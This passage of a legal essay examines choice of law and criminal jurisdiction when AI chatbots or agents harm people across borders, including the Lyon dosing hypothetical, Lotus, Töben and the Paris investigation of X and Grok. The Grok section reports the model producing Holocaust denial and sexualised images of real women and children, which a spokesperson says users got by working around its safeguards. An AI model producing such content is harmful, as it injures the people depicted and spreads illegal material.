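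In 1957, Terry McCann watched workers insulate a boiler, allegedly with asbestos, at an Oklahoma refinery. He moved to California in 1975 and learned in 2005 that he had a cancer linked to asbestos. Oklahoma barred such claims against a boiler's designer ten years after completion, while California would have allowed his. The court chose Oklahoma's law. It gave limited weight to California's interest in helping a resident because the company had acted in another state while he was living there. It also held that when a state limits liability for business done within its borders, it normally means to protect outside companies as well as local ones.

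In the Lyon case, the company acted in California, so California has a strong interest in deterring reckless releases. But the company could argue that France's refusal to award punitive damages protects foreign businesses serving French customers. In version B, where a manager in California released a model that he knew gave wrong doses, the family probably has the better argument for applying Californian law to punitive damages. Their argument for applying it to ordinary compensation is weaker, because California has less interest in compensating a French household for its losses.

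Under this test, the court chooses the law separately for each issue. The family might therefore ask for French law on liability and Californian law on damages, since French law would let them use the EU's no-fault rule. A judge might well refuse a combination that gives the family more than either law would alone. Article 15 of Rome II prevents such combinations by putting liability and damages under one law.

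Claimants can lose a case because of which law the court chooses. Ten Chinese tourists were on a bus that crashed in Arizona in 2010, killing two of them. The survivors and the families of the dead sued in Los Angeles, where the judge chose the law of Indiana, where the bus's maker was based. Indiana law required proof of negligence. The maker settled, but the trial went ahead against the Californian distributor, which had ordered the bus without $12 lap belts for the passengers. The jury found for the distributor by ten votes to two. In *Chen v. Los Angeles Truck Centers, LLC*, Chin (2019), writing for California's Supreme Court, held that the trial court did not have to reconsider the choice of law just because the Indiana company had left the case. He did not decide whether Indiana law had been the right choice.

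Since *Tolofson v. Jensen* (1994), Canadian courts outside Quebec have applied the law of the place where the wrong occurred, with a narrow exception for international cases in which that would be unjust. When somebody acts in one country and causes injury in another, courts will often treat the place of injury as the place of the wrong. In claims against manufacturers, Quebec's Civil Code lets the victim choose between the law of the manufacturer's home and the law of the place where the product was acquired.

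Suppose that a court in each place agreed to hear the claim.

| | French court | Californian court | Ontario court |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man takes the wrong dose at home in Lyon | French law | Possibly Californian law on punitive damages and French law on other issues | French law |
| He takes it on holiday in Toronto | French law if the chatbot is a product; otherwise probably Ontario law | Depends on the interests of California, France and Ontario in each issue | Ontario law |
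| A Californian tourist takes it in Lyon | Californian law | Probably Californian law | French law, unless that would be unjust |

The difference also makes OpenAI's request to move the Tumbler Ridge cases more consequential. A court in British Columbia would almost certainly apply that province's law, which tightly limits what bereaved parents can recover. A California court could apply either British Columbia's law or California's. The plaintiffs can cite *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974), in which a resident of Mexico had died in a car crash in California. The court refused to apply Mexico's limit on damages because such limits were meant to protect defendants who lived there. OpenAI can cite *McCann* to argue that British Columbia's limits also protect outside companies doing business in the province, although that argument would fit slightly awkwardly with its claim to an Ontario court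 that it did no business in Ontario.

### Harm that is hard to place

A financial loss suffered online has no obvious location. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with such a loss in *Case C‑77/24 Wunner* (2026). An Austrian had lost €18,547.67 at an online casino that had a Maltese licence but no Austrian one, and he sued two of its directors. They argued for Maltese law, under which they would not have been liable. The court located the damage in Austria, where the player lived and had gambled online. It treated the directors' conduct in Malta as irrelevant under the general rule, and the loss from his accounts as only an indirect consequence.

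An Austrian who lost her savings after following a chatbot's investment advice could argue that Austrian law also governs her claim. The analogy is good but incomplete, because the *Wunner* court relied partly on an Austrian ban that protected the player. The ruling also matters to executives, because the law that governs the tort determines whether directors are personally liable for breaking a general duty to the public. An American chief executive might therefore have to defend himself under the law of a foreign user's home country.

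Psychological harm is easier to locate if the chatbot's own user falls ill, because he suffers it directly. A user who became delusional over six months in Vienna would have a claim under Austrian law. If he had spent three of those months in Prague, a court might have to determine when he first became ill, or use the closer-connection exception. His wife's distress at watching him would probably count as an indirect consequence, as in *Lazar*.

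If a drug company publishes a leaflet containing a wrong dose written by a model, and people in twenty countries are injured, Rome II can require a court to apply twenty laws in a single lawsuit. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission on the application of Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2025) explains that a court must locate the damage separately for each victim, which makes group claims slower and more expensive. Some governments suggested grouping the victims by applicable law. One government thought the closer-connection exception would normally solve the problem, but that is less likely after *Wunner*, which requires a strict reading of the exception. California judges must also work out which laws apply before deciding whether a class action is manageable, as Chin points out.

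Suppose an AI agent run by a Californian company deletes a French hospital's records, which a cloud provider stores in Ireland and Germany. Under Rome II's preamble, damage to property occurs in the country where the property was damaged, which might suggest Irish law for some files and German law for others. A court would do better to follow the approach in *Wunner*, which treated online games as taking place where the player lives because they are hard to tie to a physical location. The damage would then be in France, where the hospital needs its records. Courts might not extend a ruling about a gambler to a hospital's data. But if a patient died because doctors could not see her allergies, she would have suffered the injury in France, wherever the records were stored.

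California's test has an advantage here because the judge does not have to find a single place of damage. She can decide that Ireland has little interest in a dispute between a French hospital and a Californian company.

### What if the terms of service choose Californian law?

A clause choosing Californian law will often fail in Europe. Article 14 rules it out for a consumer's injury claim if the parties agreed to it beforehand. It probably also fails against a small business that only clicked "accept", since the clause was hardly freely negotiated. The company could still argue that its contract creates a closer connection with California. In *Wunner*, the Court of Justice of the European Union said that a contract may support that argument, but that the law governing the contract does not automatically apply to the claim.

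A California court is more likely to enforce the clause, particularly if it covers every claim "arising out of or related to" the service. That could hurt the company, because a user could rely on the clause to seek punitive damages that would be unavailable under his home law. A clause that covers only contract disputes would not have this effect.

As with forum clauses, none of this affects a stranger whom the model injures.

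### The Commission's review

In January 2025 the Commission published its first general review of Rome II, covering more than fifteen years of use, and concluded that the regulation generally works well. Most member states had little experience of choosing the law for AI claims, and those that expected problems did not specify any. Some thought it was too early to write special rules for AI, or doubted the need for them because Rome II was designed to apply regardless of the technology involved. The Commission concluded that "the time may not yet be ripe" for such rules.

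That conclusion is less cautious than it sounds, because the Commission selected three subjects for further study and possible amendment: privacy and reputation, damage that occurs in many countries at once, and purely financial loss. A chatbot raises these problems when it falsely accuses someone of a crime, injures users in twenty countries or gives financially ruinous advice. If legislators solved these problems for all claims, they might have little left to do for AI in particular.

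Fossati finds the Commission's position unsatisfactory because the EU has just written new rules for AI without saying how they fit with the rules on choice of law. The EU's product liability directive doesn't specify when it applies in cross-border cases, so it helps a victim only if the ordinary choice-of-law rules make a member state's law apply.

### The European Parliament's proposal of 2020

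In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a regulation on AI liability and supplied a draft. The draft made operators of high-risk systems strictly liable for harm, and operators of other systems liable if they were at fault. It applied where an AI system had caused harm "on the territory of the Union". For fault-based claims, the law of the member state where the harm occurred would have set time limits and the amount of compensation.

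von Hein (2020), in *Forward to the Past*, called this approach "a regrettable step backwards". The draft looked only at the place of harm. It had no exception for parties who live in the same country or for a closer connection elsewhere, and it left out the list that favours a product victim's home law. He also pointed out that it never mentioned Rome II.

His criticism is strongest for travellers. A person from Lyon hurt by an AI system in Toronto would have fallen outside the draft, although Rome II's product rule could have applied French law to her claim. But most people use chatbots at home, where the two approaches usually lead to the same law. He also objected that the draft voided any agreement limiting the victim's rights. The ban is good protection against terms of service, but it also covered agreements made after the harm, which could have made cases difficult to settle.

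The draft never became law, and the AI Liability Directive that the Commission later proposed and withdrew contained no rules on choosing the law.

### The victim's home law or the developer's?

Fossati proposes new rules because he thinks the present ones favour victims too much. One option is to apply the law of the country where the damage had its "most significant impact". Each case would then have a single law, but judges would have so much discretion that neither side could predict which law it would be.

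He prefers to keep the law of the victim's home and give developers a better defence. A developer could rely on its own country's law if it proved that it had not intended to market the system where the victim lived. Courts would look at factors such as the language and currency of its website, its telephone numbers and its domain name. These tests suit a hotel or a shop better than a chatbot. A company might have an English website with prices in dollars and still serve a million people in France, because the model answers in French. If the company knows from its records where its users are, the design of its website should not let it escape their law.

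For hosted models, the victim's home law is the better starting point, although developers reasonably complain that it makes their liability hard to predict. A small firm cannot study the tort law of every country before it releases a model, and Fossati warns that the present rule could discourage firms from offering AI systems online. But a company that hosts its model can see roughly where its users are, buy insurance for those markets and block countries whose law it will not accept. The user in Lyon can do none of this and has no reason to know Californian law. If the developer's home law governed everywhere, companies would also have a reason to move to countries with weak liability rules.

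The argument is weaker for a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download, because it cannot see where people use the model or block its use in a particular country. Rome II's existing test of foreseeable marketing could protect such a developer in some cases, if courts did not assume that everything on the internet is foreseeable everywhere.

The victim's home law does not always favour the victim. If someone in a country with weak product rules sues a French developer in France, the court will normally apply that country's weaker law under Rome II, so the claimant cannot use the EU's directive. Fossati would make the directive's protections mandatory in such cases. Under the narrow reading of article 16, legislators would probably have to make them mandatory expressly.

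Article 7 of Rome II makes an exception for pollution, letting the victim choose between the law of the place where the damage occurred and the law of the place where the polluter acted. A similar choice for AI claims would let a foreign victim hold a company to the standard of the company's home country. It would also expose the company to whichever law was more generous to the victim, and victims in twenty countries could all choose the same law.

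## When may a country prosecute someone who acted abroad?

A French criminal court can apply only French criminal law. It couldn't try the company under California's law of manslaughter, even though a French civil court could apply Californian law to the Lyon family's claim. A prosecution therefore depends on how far a country's own criminal law extends to conduct abroad, and whether it covers a manager who has never been to that country.

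States usually rely on one of four connections with a crime. The least controversial is that the accused acted on the state's territory, as the company did in California. A state may also prosecute because the crime had effects on its territory, as France could over the death in Lyon. It may prosecute its own citizens for what they do abroad, so France might charge a French engineer at the company's Californian office. Some states also prosecute foreigners who harm their citizens abroad. This ground is the most disputed, because the criminal law of a traveller's home country then applies to anyone who harms her, wherever she is.

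"Effects" can include both part of the crime and its later consequences. Homicide requires a death, so when the man dies in Lyon, part of the crime happens in France. If news of the death also makes a French hospital lose patients, that loss isn't part of the crime, and a state that relied on it would have a much weaker claim to jurisdiction.

Several states can have jurisdiction at once. French law bars a second trial after a final foreign judgment mainly when the crime took place outside France, so an acquittal in California would probably not prevent a French prosecution over the death in Lyon.

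### The *Lotus* case

On 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish coal ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas. The *Boz-Kourt* sank, and eight Turkish people died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities asked Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch, to come ashore and give evidence, and then arrested him. A Turkish court sentenced him to 80 days in prison and a fine of 22 pounds for manslaughter. The captain of the *Boz-Kourt*, Hassan Bey, received a slightly heavier sentence.

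France protested, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice (1927), the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. France argued that Turkey could try a foreigner for what he had done on a French ship only if a rule of international law allowed it. Turkey replied that it could hold the trial unless a rule forbade it. The twelve judges split evenly, and the court's president, Max Huber, decided the case for Turkey with his casting vote.

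The court held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. Under that rule, a Turkish warship could not have sent an officer aboard the *Lotus* at sea to investigate. But the court also held that a state may apply its law in its own courts to events abroad unless a specific rule prohibits this. It found no such rule for collisions. It treated a ship on the high seas like the territory of the country whose flag it flies, so the deaths had in effect happened in Turkey.

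The case became the leading authority partly because it concerned negligence. If Demons had fired a gun at the *Boz-Kourt*, the court could have relied on his intention to hurt people there. Both governments agreed that he had intended no harm, so the judges had to consider whether an unintended death was enough for Turkey to prosecute. They observed that the law punishes manslaughter for its effects rather than for the accused's intention. The careless act and the deaths were "legally, entirely inseparable", so each country could prosecute the whole event. The court left it to Turkish law to decide whether manslaughter takes place where the victim dies, and held only that international law did not prevent Turkey from taking that view.

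One of the dissenting judges, Bernard Loder, thought the case should have gone the other way because there was no intent. He accepted that if somebody shoots across a border or posts a bomb, the law can treat the crime as happening where the victim is, because the attacker means to cause harm there. But he called this a legal fiction and would not extend it to an officer who was trying to avoid an accident. He also argued that Demons was bound by French navigation rules, so only the French authorities could decide whether he had broken them. The manager in the Lyon example could make both arguments.

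States later reversed the result for ships through treaties in 1952, 1958 and 1982. Under the 1982 treaty, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the ship's flag state or the accused's own country may prosecute an officer over a collision on the high seas. Under that rule, only France could have tried Demons. No comparable treaty covers products or software.

The court's broader idea, that states may do whatever no rule forbids, has also lost support. In 2002, three judges of the International Court of Justice described it as the high-water mark of a laissez-faire era that had largely passed. Many lawyers now expect a state to show a genuine connection with the crime, and a death on its own soil is a strong one. The narrower principle about effects has lasted. In 2020, an arbitral tribunal found that both Italy and India had jurisdiction over the killing of two Indian fishermen by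 marines on an Italian tanker, although the marines' immunity as Italian officials prevented India from trying them.

### How far national laws reach

International law limits a country's power to prosecute people who acted abroad, and each country decides how much of that power its courts may use. In Germany, according to the translation in UNODC's *Section 9* (1998), a crime takes place wherever the offender acted or should have acted, and wherever the result occurs "if it is an element of the offence". Death is an element of negligent homicide, so if the man had taken the wrong dose and died in Munich, German law would have covered the manager in California. If a German died in Lyon, prosecutors would need section 7 of the criminal code. In UNODC's translation, that section applies German law to an offence abroad against a German if the act is also a crime where it took place, or if no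 country's criminal law applies there.

Section 9 also treats people who help with a crime as acting both where they helped and where the main crime took place. An employee in California who knowingly helped a gunman in Munich would therefore come under German law.

French law reaches further. Under article 113-2 of Legifrance's *Code pénal* (2022), an offence is committed in France if any of its constituent facts occurs there, which covers the death in Lyon. Article 113-2-1 also treats an offence as committed in France if it is committed through an electronic communications network against a person who lives there or an organisation based there. This second article could matter if the man from Lyon took the dose on holiday in Toronto. The prosecutor would have to persuade the court that the company had committed involuntary homicide "through" a network merely because its answer reached him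 online.

Article 113-7 applies French law to serious crimes committed abroad against a French citizen, and to lesser offences that carry a prison sentence. Unlike Germany's section 7, it does not require the conduct to be a crime in the country where it happened. For lesser offences such as involuntary homicide, only the public prosecutor can start the case, after a complaint from the victim or the family or a formal report from that country. France prosecuted a foreign company, the Spanish airline Swiftair, over a plane crash in Mali that killed 116 people, 54 of them French.

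Canadian courts ask whether the crime has a "real and substantial link" with Canada. The Supreme Court of Canada set out this test in *Libman v. The Queen* (1985), a case about salesmen in Toronto who telephoned Americans and sold them shares in worthless mining companies. The buyers lived in the United States and sent their money to Central America, but the court held that Canada could prosecute because a significant part of the fraud had taken place in Canada. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI made its decisions in California, but the victims were in Canada, and their deaths would probably provide the link. A prosecutor who blamed OpenAI for not calling the police would still have to show that the company had a legal duty to act.

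In the United States, courts presume that Congress does not mean its statutes to apply abroad unless it clearly indicates otherwise. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), a court that finds no such indication asks whether the conduct the statute mainly addresses happened in the United States. The presumption gives a foreign developer little protection when its model causes a death in Ohio, because the death occurs in the United States and state rather than federal law covers most homicides. Under the Model Penal Code, a state has jurisdiction if either the conduct or the result occurs there.

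Older American case law helps a prosecutor less in a negligence case. In *Strassheim v. Daily* (1911), the Supreme Court let Michigan pursue a man who had acted in Illinois, because a state may punish outside acts "intended to produce and producing detrimental effects within it". Following Loder's reasoning in *Lotus*, a careless developer could argue that it intended no effects anywhere.

The table supposes that a developer's carelessness abroad causes a death.

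| | The victim dies in the prosecuting country | The victim is its citizen but dies in another country |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes | Only if the act is also a crime where it took place, or no criminal law applies there |
| France | Yes | Yes, if the prosecutor decides to act after a complaint or report |
| Canada | Probably, if the link is real and substantial | Generally no |
| United States | Usually, under state law | Generally no, with exceptions chiefly for terrorism |

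California's power to prosecute the Lyon death is not certain. Its Penal Code allows the state to punish a crime committed there "in whole or in part", which seems to fit a careless release. But the more specific provision on acts in California that lead to a crime elsewhere requires intent to commit a crime. A manager charged with involuntary manslaughter had no such intent, so his lawyers could argue that only France can try him.

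### Töben and content that anyone can open

German courts have changed their view on whether posting illegal content abroad is a crime in Germany if people there can read it. Fredrick Töben, a German-born Australian citizen, ran the Adelaide Institute and denied the Holocaust in English-language articles on an Australian server. According to *Transnational Jurisdiction for Cybercrimes de lege lata and de lege ferenda* (Ibold, 2020), the authorities arrested him while he was visiting Germany. In 1999 a court in Mannheim sentenced him to ten months in prison, mainly for insulting Jewish survivors and disparaging the memory of the dead. It also convicted him of incitement for an open letter he had sent to people in Germany, but not for the web pages he had posted only in Australia.

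Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH (2000), held that the incitement law covered those pages too, even though prosecutors had not shown that anyone in Germany except the investigating police officer had opened them. The court found it was enough that the pages could disturb the peace in Germany, and it counted that potential as a "result" under section 9.

The judges relied on the articles' content as well as their accessibility, although the ruling is often associated with the idea that accessibility alone is enough. The articles were almost entirely about Germany, and Töben wanted Germans to read them. The court considered that the crime's special connection with German history satisfied international law. It still ordered a new trial, because the judge in Mannheim had made Töben keep a lawyer who feared prosecution himself and offered almost no defence.

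In 2014 the same court took a narrower view of section 9 in the case of a man who had travelled to the Czech Republic and uploaded swastikas to YouTube, where people in Germany saw them. A paper from Germany's parliament, the Bundestag (2018), explains that he could not be guilty under German law of displaying banned symbols. The BGH (2016) took the same approach in the case of a German woman who had denied the Holocaust in a lecture in Switzerland. It held that a result must be a change in the outside world that is separable from the act, so potential for harm alone does not count. German law still applied to her because she was German and the lecture was also a crime in Switzerland.

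The court did not formally overrule the Töben decision, but Ibold concludes from these cases and a 2018 case about internet radio that the law has changed. She supports the change because the earlier approach would have made German criminal law a more or less global standard for online speech. She thinks parliament, not the courts, should close any gaps. A government bill closed the gap for certain content offences, but only when the offender was German or had the basis of his livelihood in Germany. The rule took effect in 2021 and would not cover an Australian living in Adelaide.

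France has moved in a similar direction. In an old reply published by the Assemblée nationale, a minister claimed that French courts had jurisdiction whenever people in France could open a website. In 2016, however, the Court of Cassation held that a statement was not published in France merely because people there could access it.

These limits help a foreign developer whose model produces banned symbols or illegal opinions, but not if the model's advice kills somebody, because a death is the kind of separate result that the German court now requires. A concrete danger can also be enough. If Germany adopted offences like those Italy plans for missing safety measures, it could probably apply them to a foreign developer once its model had put someone in Germany in concrete danger.

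### Carelessness in California, a death in Lyon

The death gives France jurisdiction, but the careless design and testing decisions were made in California, perhaps a year earlier and with no particular user in mind. France and California may expect different precautions. If France required chatbots to refuse questions about doses and California did not, a company could follow every California rule and still break the French one.

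Even if both places expected the same tests, they would still require different degrees of fault, so the failure to test in version A might be a crime in Lyon but only grounds for a lawsuit in San Francisco.

Under Rome II, a judge in a civil case must take account of the safety rules in force where the company acted. French criminal law has no equivalent rule. A criminal judge could hear evidence about Californian practice when deciding what a careful developer would have done, but following Californian rules would not be a complete defence.

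*Lotus* gives only limited support for judging a foreigner by local standards. France had argued that the case depended on French navigation rules. The Permanent Court of International Justice answered that the need to consider such rules did not prevent an ordinary criminal trial, and pointed out that states had agreed uniform rules at an international conference. A Turkish judge could therefore apply rules that Demons already had to follow. Developers have no set of detailed rules that every country accepts, so *Lotus* supports France's power to try a foreign developer more strongly than it supports the fairness of applying a purely French standard.

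### Did the developer have fair notice?

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the principle that people should be able to find out what is a crime before they act, but it does not require perfect certainty. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager convicted of illegally selling medicines complained that the law's definition of a medicine was too vague. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed, holding that a law can be clear enough even if people need legal advice to understand it. The court expected professionals to take special care in judging the risks of their work.

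American courts have also held that defendants need not know which country might prosecute them. In *United States v. Al Kassar* (2011), arms dealers had agreed in Spain to sell weapons to men they thought were Colombian guerrillas planning to kill Americans. The appeals court held that the dealers had fair warning if they could reasonably understand that their conduct was criminal and that some country might prosecute them for it.

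This reasoning works well for arms dealing but badly for simple negligence. The manager in version A may have done nothing that his own country treats as a crime, so he can reasonably complain that he had no warning. The manager in version B has a weaker complaint, because a Californian prosecutor might also charge him with manslaughter.

The best answer to the complaint about notice is that the company chose to serve France. It offered the chatbot to French users, perhaps took their money, and could have blocked them or asked a French lawyer what the law required. A drug manufacturer that sells in France cannot expect French courts to ignore French safety rules because its laboratory is in California. The same should be true of a company whose chatbot gives medical advice to many people in France. The company might not know exactly how many tests a judge would expect, but French companies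 face that uncertainty too.

This answer is less convincing when the accused is an employee. An engineer who builds a medicine filter may have no say in where the company offers the chatbot. This matters more in Germany than in France, because German courts can convict only individuals. Prosecutors would treat employees more fairly by focusing on the managers who decided to launch in Germany and were responsible for checking its rules.

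As in civil claims, the company's choice of market matters less if it published the model for anyone to download, or if it blocked French users and one of them disguised his location. A prosecutor would then need other evidence that the company should have foreseen that someone in France would use its model.

French and German law both excuse someone who made an unavoidable mistake about the law, but a large company with lawyers will rarely be able to show that its mistake was unavoidable. A legislature could protect foreign developers further by requiring that their conduct also be a crime in their home country, even when the death occurred in the prosecuting country. That would spare the manager in version A an unexpected prosecution, but it would also let the country with the weakest criminal law decide how careless a developer could be elsewhere without being punished.

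## What happens when the suspects and the evidence are in another country?

French law may cover the death in Lyon, but under the rule in *Lotus*, French police can't search an office in San Francisco or arrest a manager there without American permission. French investigators must ask the United States for help, and American officials can refuse.

She may not need them to find out what the chatbot said, because the conversation is probably still on the man's phone. But the company's test records and the messages about releasing the model are in California, and without that evidence she would struggle to prove that anybody was at fault.

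### How one country asks another for evidence

States help each other gather evidence for criminal cases through mutual legal assistance, usually under a treaty. France and the United States signed theirs in 1998. A request for the test report in version B would go through five steps:

1. A French investigating judge describes the suspected crime, the evidence she wants and why it matters.
2. The French justice ministry sends the request to the US Justice Department's Office of International Affairs.
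3. That office checks the request against the treaty and American law, and often asks for more detail.
4. If it accepts the request, an American prosecutor asks a federal judge for a subpoena or a search warrant.
5. The company hands over the material, and the office sends it to Paris.

In 2013 a panel of experts appointed by President Obama estimated that the United States took about ten months on average to answer a request. A US federal judge can authorise a search for a foreign case only if the conduct would carry more than a year in prison under federal or state law. To obtain the contents of someone's messages, investigators need a warrant based on probable cause, meaning good reason to believe the messages contain evidence of a crime.

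The treaty lets either country refuse to help if the offence is political, or if helping would harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. Political offences are traditionally crimes such as treason, or violence during an uprising. A government that only suspects a foreign prosecutor of political motives can usually refuse more easily by citing its essential interests, which the treaty does not define.

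The International Court of Justice considered a similar clause in 2008, after France refused to give Djibouti a judge's file on the death of a French magistrate there. The court held that a state has wide discretion in deciding what harms its essential interests, as long as it acts in good faith. It still found that France had broken its treaty with Djibouti, because France's letter of refusal gave no reasons.

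### How extradition works

To put the manager on trial in person, France would have to ask the United States to extradite him. Under the two countries' 1996 treaty, the offence must be punishable by at least a year in prison in both countries. An American judge checks this and decides whether there is probable cause to believe that the manager committed the crime, but not whether he is guilty. If the judge approves the request, the Secretary of State makes the final decision on whether to extradite him.

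The United States extradites its own citizens, but France sends its citizens only to other EU countries. If a French engineer at the company had moved back to Lyon, California could not get her extradited, although France could try her itself. No country can extradite a company. A French court could convict the company without any of its managers present, and France would then have to collect the fine.

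### When is carelessness a crime in both countries?

Dual criminality is the rule that the conduct must be a crime in both countries. In *Collins v. Loisel* (1922), the US Supreme Court held that the two crimes need not have the same name or scope, as long as the particular act is criminal in both places. American judges compare the act with federal law, the law of the state where the accused is found and sometimes the law of most states. A foreign negligence charge can therefore pass this test only if the evidence shows a degree of carelessness that American law also punishes.

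In California, involuntary manslaughter requires gross negligence and carries up to four years in prison. The manager in version B could probably be extradited if the French file showed that he had read the test report, knew that errors could kill and could easily have blocked questions about doses. If the file showed only that he had misjudged a small risk, an American judge should refuse extradition.

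In version A, the result could depend on which country made the request. Suppose the man had died in Munich and German prosecutors charged an engineer with simple negligence for failing to test. California punishes simple negligence only in special situations such as fatal driving, so the request would probably fail. France requires serious fault for indirectly causing a death, and a Californian court might well regard that as gross negligence, so a French request for the same engineer might succeed more easily.

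Whether the US extradites a suspect can also depend on state law. Ireland wanted to try George Exoo, an American minister, for helping a woman in Dublin to kill herself. In 2007 a federal judge in West Virginia refused to extradite him because such help was not a felony under federal law or the laws of West Virginia and most other states. California does punish people who deliberately help or encourage a suicide, so a similar request might succeed there. Even if a chatbot's words encouraged a suicide, a prosecutor would still have to show that a person at the AI company had acted deliberately.

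Within the EU, a European arrest warrant goes directly from one country's judges to another's, and ministers have no veto. For 32 categories of serious crime, judges do not check dual criminality. The list includes murder but not negligent homicide, so a country can still require that check in a case like the one in Lyon.

### The Paris investigation of X and Grok

In April 2026 the US Justice Department reportedly refused to help France investigate Elon Musk's social network X and its built-in chatbot, Grok. The case illustrates how a refusal works, but French prosecutors are not pursuing negligence.

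The French investigation into X began on 12 January 2025, when the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office (2025) received reports from a member of parliament and a senior official that somebody might be using X's algorithm for foreign interference. The member of parliament, Éric Bothorel, also complained about Elon Musk's personal interventions in the platform, according to *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026). On 9 July prosecutors put the gendarmerie, one of France's national police forces, in charge and named two suspected offences: tampering with a data-processing system and fraudulently extracting data from one. X said the authorities had demanded its recommendation algorithm and real-time data on all users' posts. It refused and called the investigation politically motivated.

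Prosecutors added Grok to the case that November. It had written in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for "disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus", as Petrequin (2026) reports in *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X's alleged "complicity"*. Holocaust denial is a crime in France. Grok later posted that the answer was wrong. The same month, prosecutors added suspected complicity in possessing and distributing sexual images of children. X's reports of such material in France to an American clearing house had fallen by 81.4% between June and October, after a change in its detection tool, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercrime Unit of Paris Prosecutors Raid Elon Musk's X Offices in France*.

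Around the new year, users prompted Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children, and prosecutors extended the investigation again. Hendrix cites a *New York Times* investigation that found millions of such images on X, apparently made without consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. These estimates cover the whole platform, and prosecutors have not said publicly how many victims were in France.

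On 3 February 2026, investigators searched X's French offices. Europol, the EU police agency, was present. The Paris prosecutor's office (2026) invited Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews on 20 April and called X employees as witnesses the same week. It described its approach as "constructive" and said it wanted X to comply with French law. X called the search "law enforcement theater", according to Cyber Daily.

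In March the prosecutors reported a further suspicion to the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. They suggested that somebody might have orchestrated the deepfake controversy to raise the value of X and of xAI, Grok's developer, before a planned stock market listing.

The Justice Department reportedly refused to assist the French investigation of X in a letter dated 17 April. The *Wall Street Journal* saw the letter, but Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to Sultan, in *US Justice Department refuses to assist French probe into Musk's X*. The department justified its refusal by accusing France of using criminal law to regulate "a public square for the free expression of ideas and opinions", contrary to the First Amendment. It also described the French requests as an effort to draw the United States into a "politically charged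 criminal proceeding" against a social media company's business. An xAI official thanked the department and denied any wrongdoing.

The prosecutors replied that they did not know about the letter and that the French constitution guarantees judicial independence, as Sultan and Hummel report in *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe*. Musk and Yaccarino did not attend on 20 April. They were not obliged to, according to Bernama's *France opens judicial probe into Musk and X after interview no-show* (2026).

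On 6 May the prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge. The Paris prosecutor's office (2026) listed nine sets of alleged offences and asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. In France, that step comes before any decision to hold a trial. If the suspects don't answer a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that also places them under formal investigation (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026).

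In a book published in September, Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime unit, also called for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, according to *Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026). As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no public report that the judges had done so.

### What the prosecutors would have to prove

French law requires intent for offences of this kind unless the legislature has expressly provided that carelessness is enough. The table lists the allegations, combining the two about computer systems, and compares them roughly with American law.

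| Alleged offence | State of mind in French law | Is there a similar US crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Complicity in possessing and distributing sexual images of minors | Knowingly helping | Yes |
| Distributing sexual deepfakes without consent | Intent | Yes, under a federal law of 2025 |
| Denying crimes against humanity | Intent | No; the First Amendment protects it |
| Running a platform to enable illegal transactions | Knowledge | Sometimes, as in the Backpage case |
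| Distorting a computer system, or fraudulently extracting data from one | Intent | Mainly if the person had no permission to use the system |
| Breaching the secrecy of electronic messages | Intent | Yes |
| Collecting personal data unfairly or illegally | Intent | No general federal crime |
| Processing personal data without security measures | Probably intent | No general federal crime |

The last offence is the closest to negligence. But the general rule about intent probably applies to it, because the article that defines it does not mention carelessness, while a neighbouring article on data processing does.

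Intent will be difficult to prove. The fall in X's reports of child abuse images could mean someone chose to detect less, or only that a new tool worked badly. Either might be enough under a negligence rule, but complicity requires that somebody knew what X was helping to spread. Quartz reports that the prosecutors also allege Musk and X knew how people were using Grok. If emails or internal reports confirm that, the case over the deepfakes becomes much stronger. Intent is harder to prove for the Auschwitz post, because a model wrote it and perhaps no employee saw it before it appeared.

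The table also shows that the American objection is stronger for some allegations than for others. Holocaust denial is legal in the United States. The First Amendment probably also protects much of what a platform does when it ranks posts, but it does not protect sexual images of children. The Justice Department could have helped investigate those images and refused the rest of the request.

The department has helped Paris in a similar case. On 12 June 2026, American authorities seized a deepfake website on the same day that French prosecutors sought the detention of its operator, a computer specialist from Nice. According to the Paris prosecutor's office (2026), he faced charges of running a platform for illegal transactions and complicity in distributing deepfakes. Both charges resemble allegations against X. One comparison can't establish why the department refused to help in the X case,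 but the type of offence does not seem to be the whole explanation.

The refusal does not bind US states. Oregon and Virginia sued X and related companies in November 2026, alleging that they had misled consumers about Grok's safeguards. A spokesperson for SpaceX Super Intelligence, one of the companies sued, said that users had deliberately broken the terms of service and worked around the safeguards (Silverman 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). These are civil suits under consumer law, but if internal documents become public through them, French judges could read those documents without the Justice Department's help.

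### Bhopal

Two older cases did involve negligence, and they ended very differently for the foreign managers. On the night of 2 December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of Union Carbide India, which owned the factory. Warren Anderson, the American company's chairman, flew to Bhopal a few days later. Police arrested him, but he was released on bail and left the country.

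In 1986 a federal judge in New York sent the victims' civil claims to India, where most of the witnesses and records were, and an appeals court agreed the next year. Union Carbide settled the claims in 1989 for $470 million.

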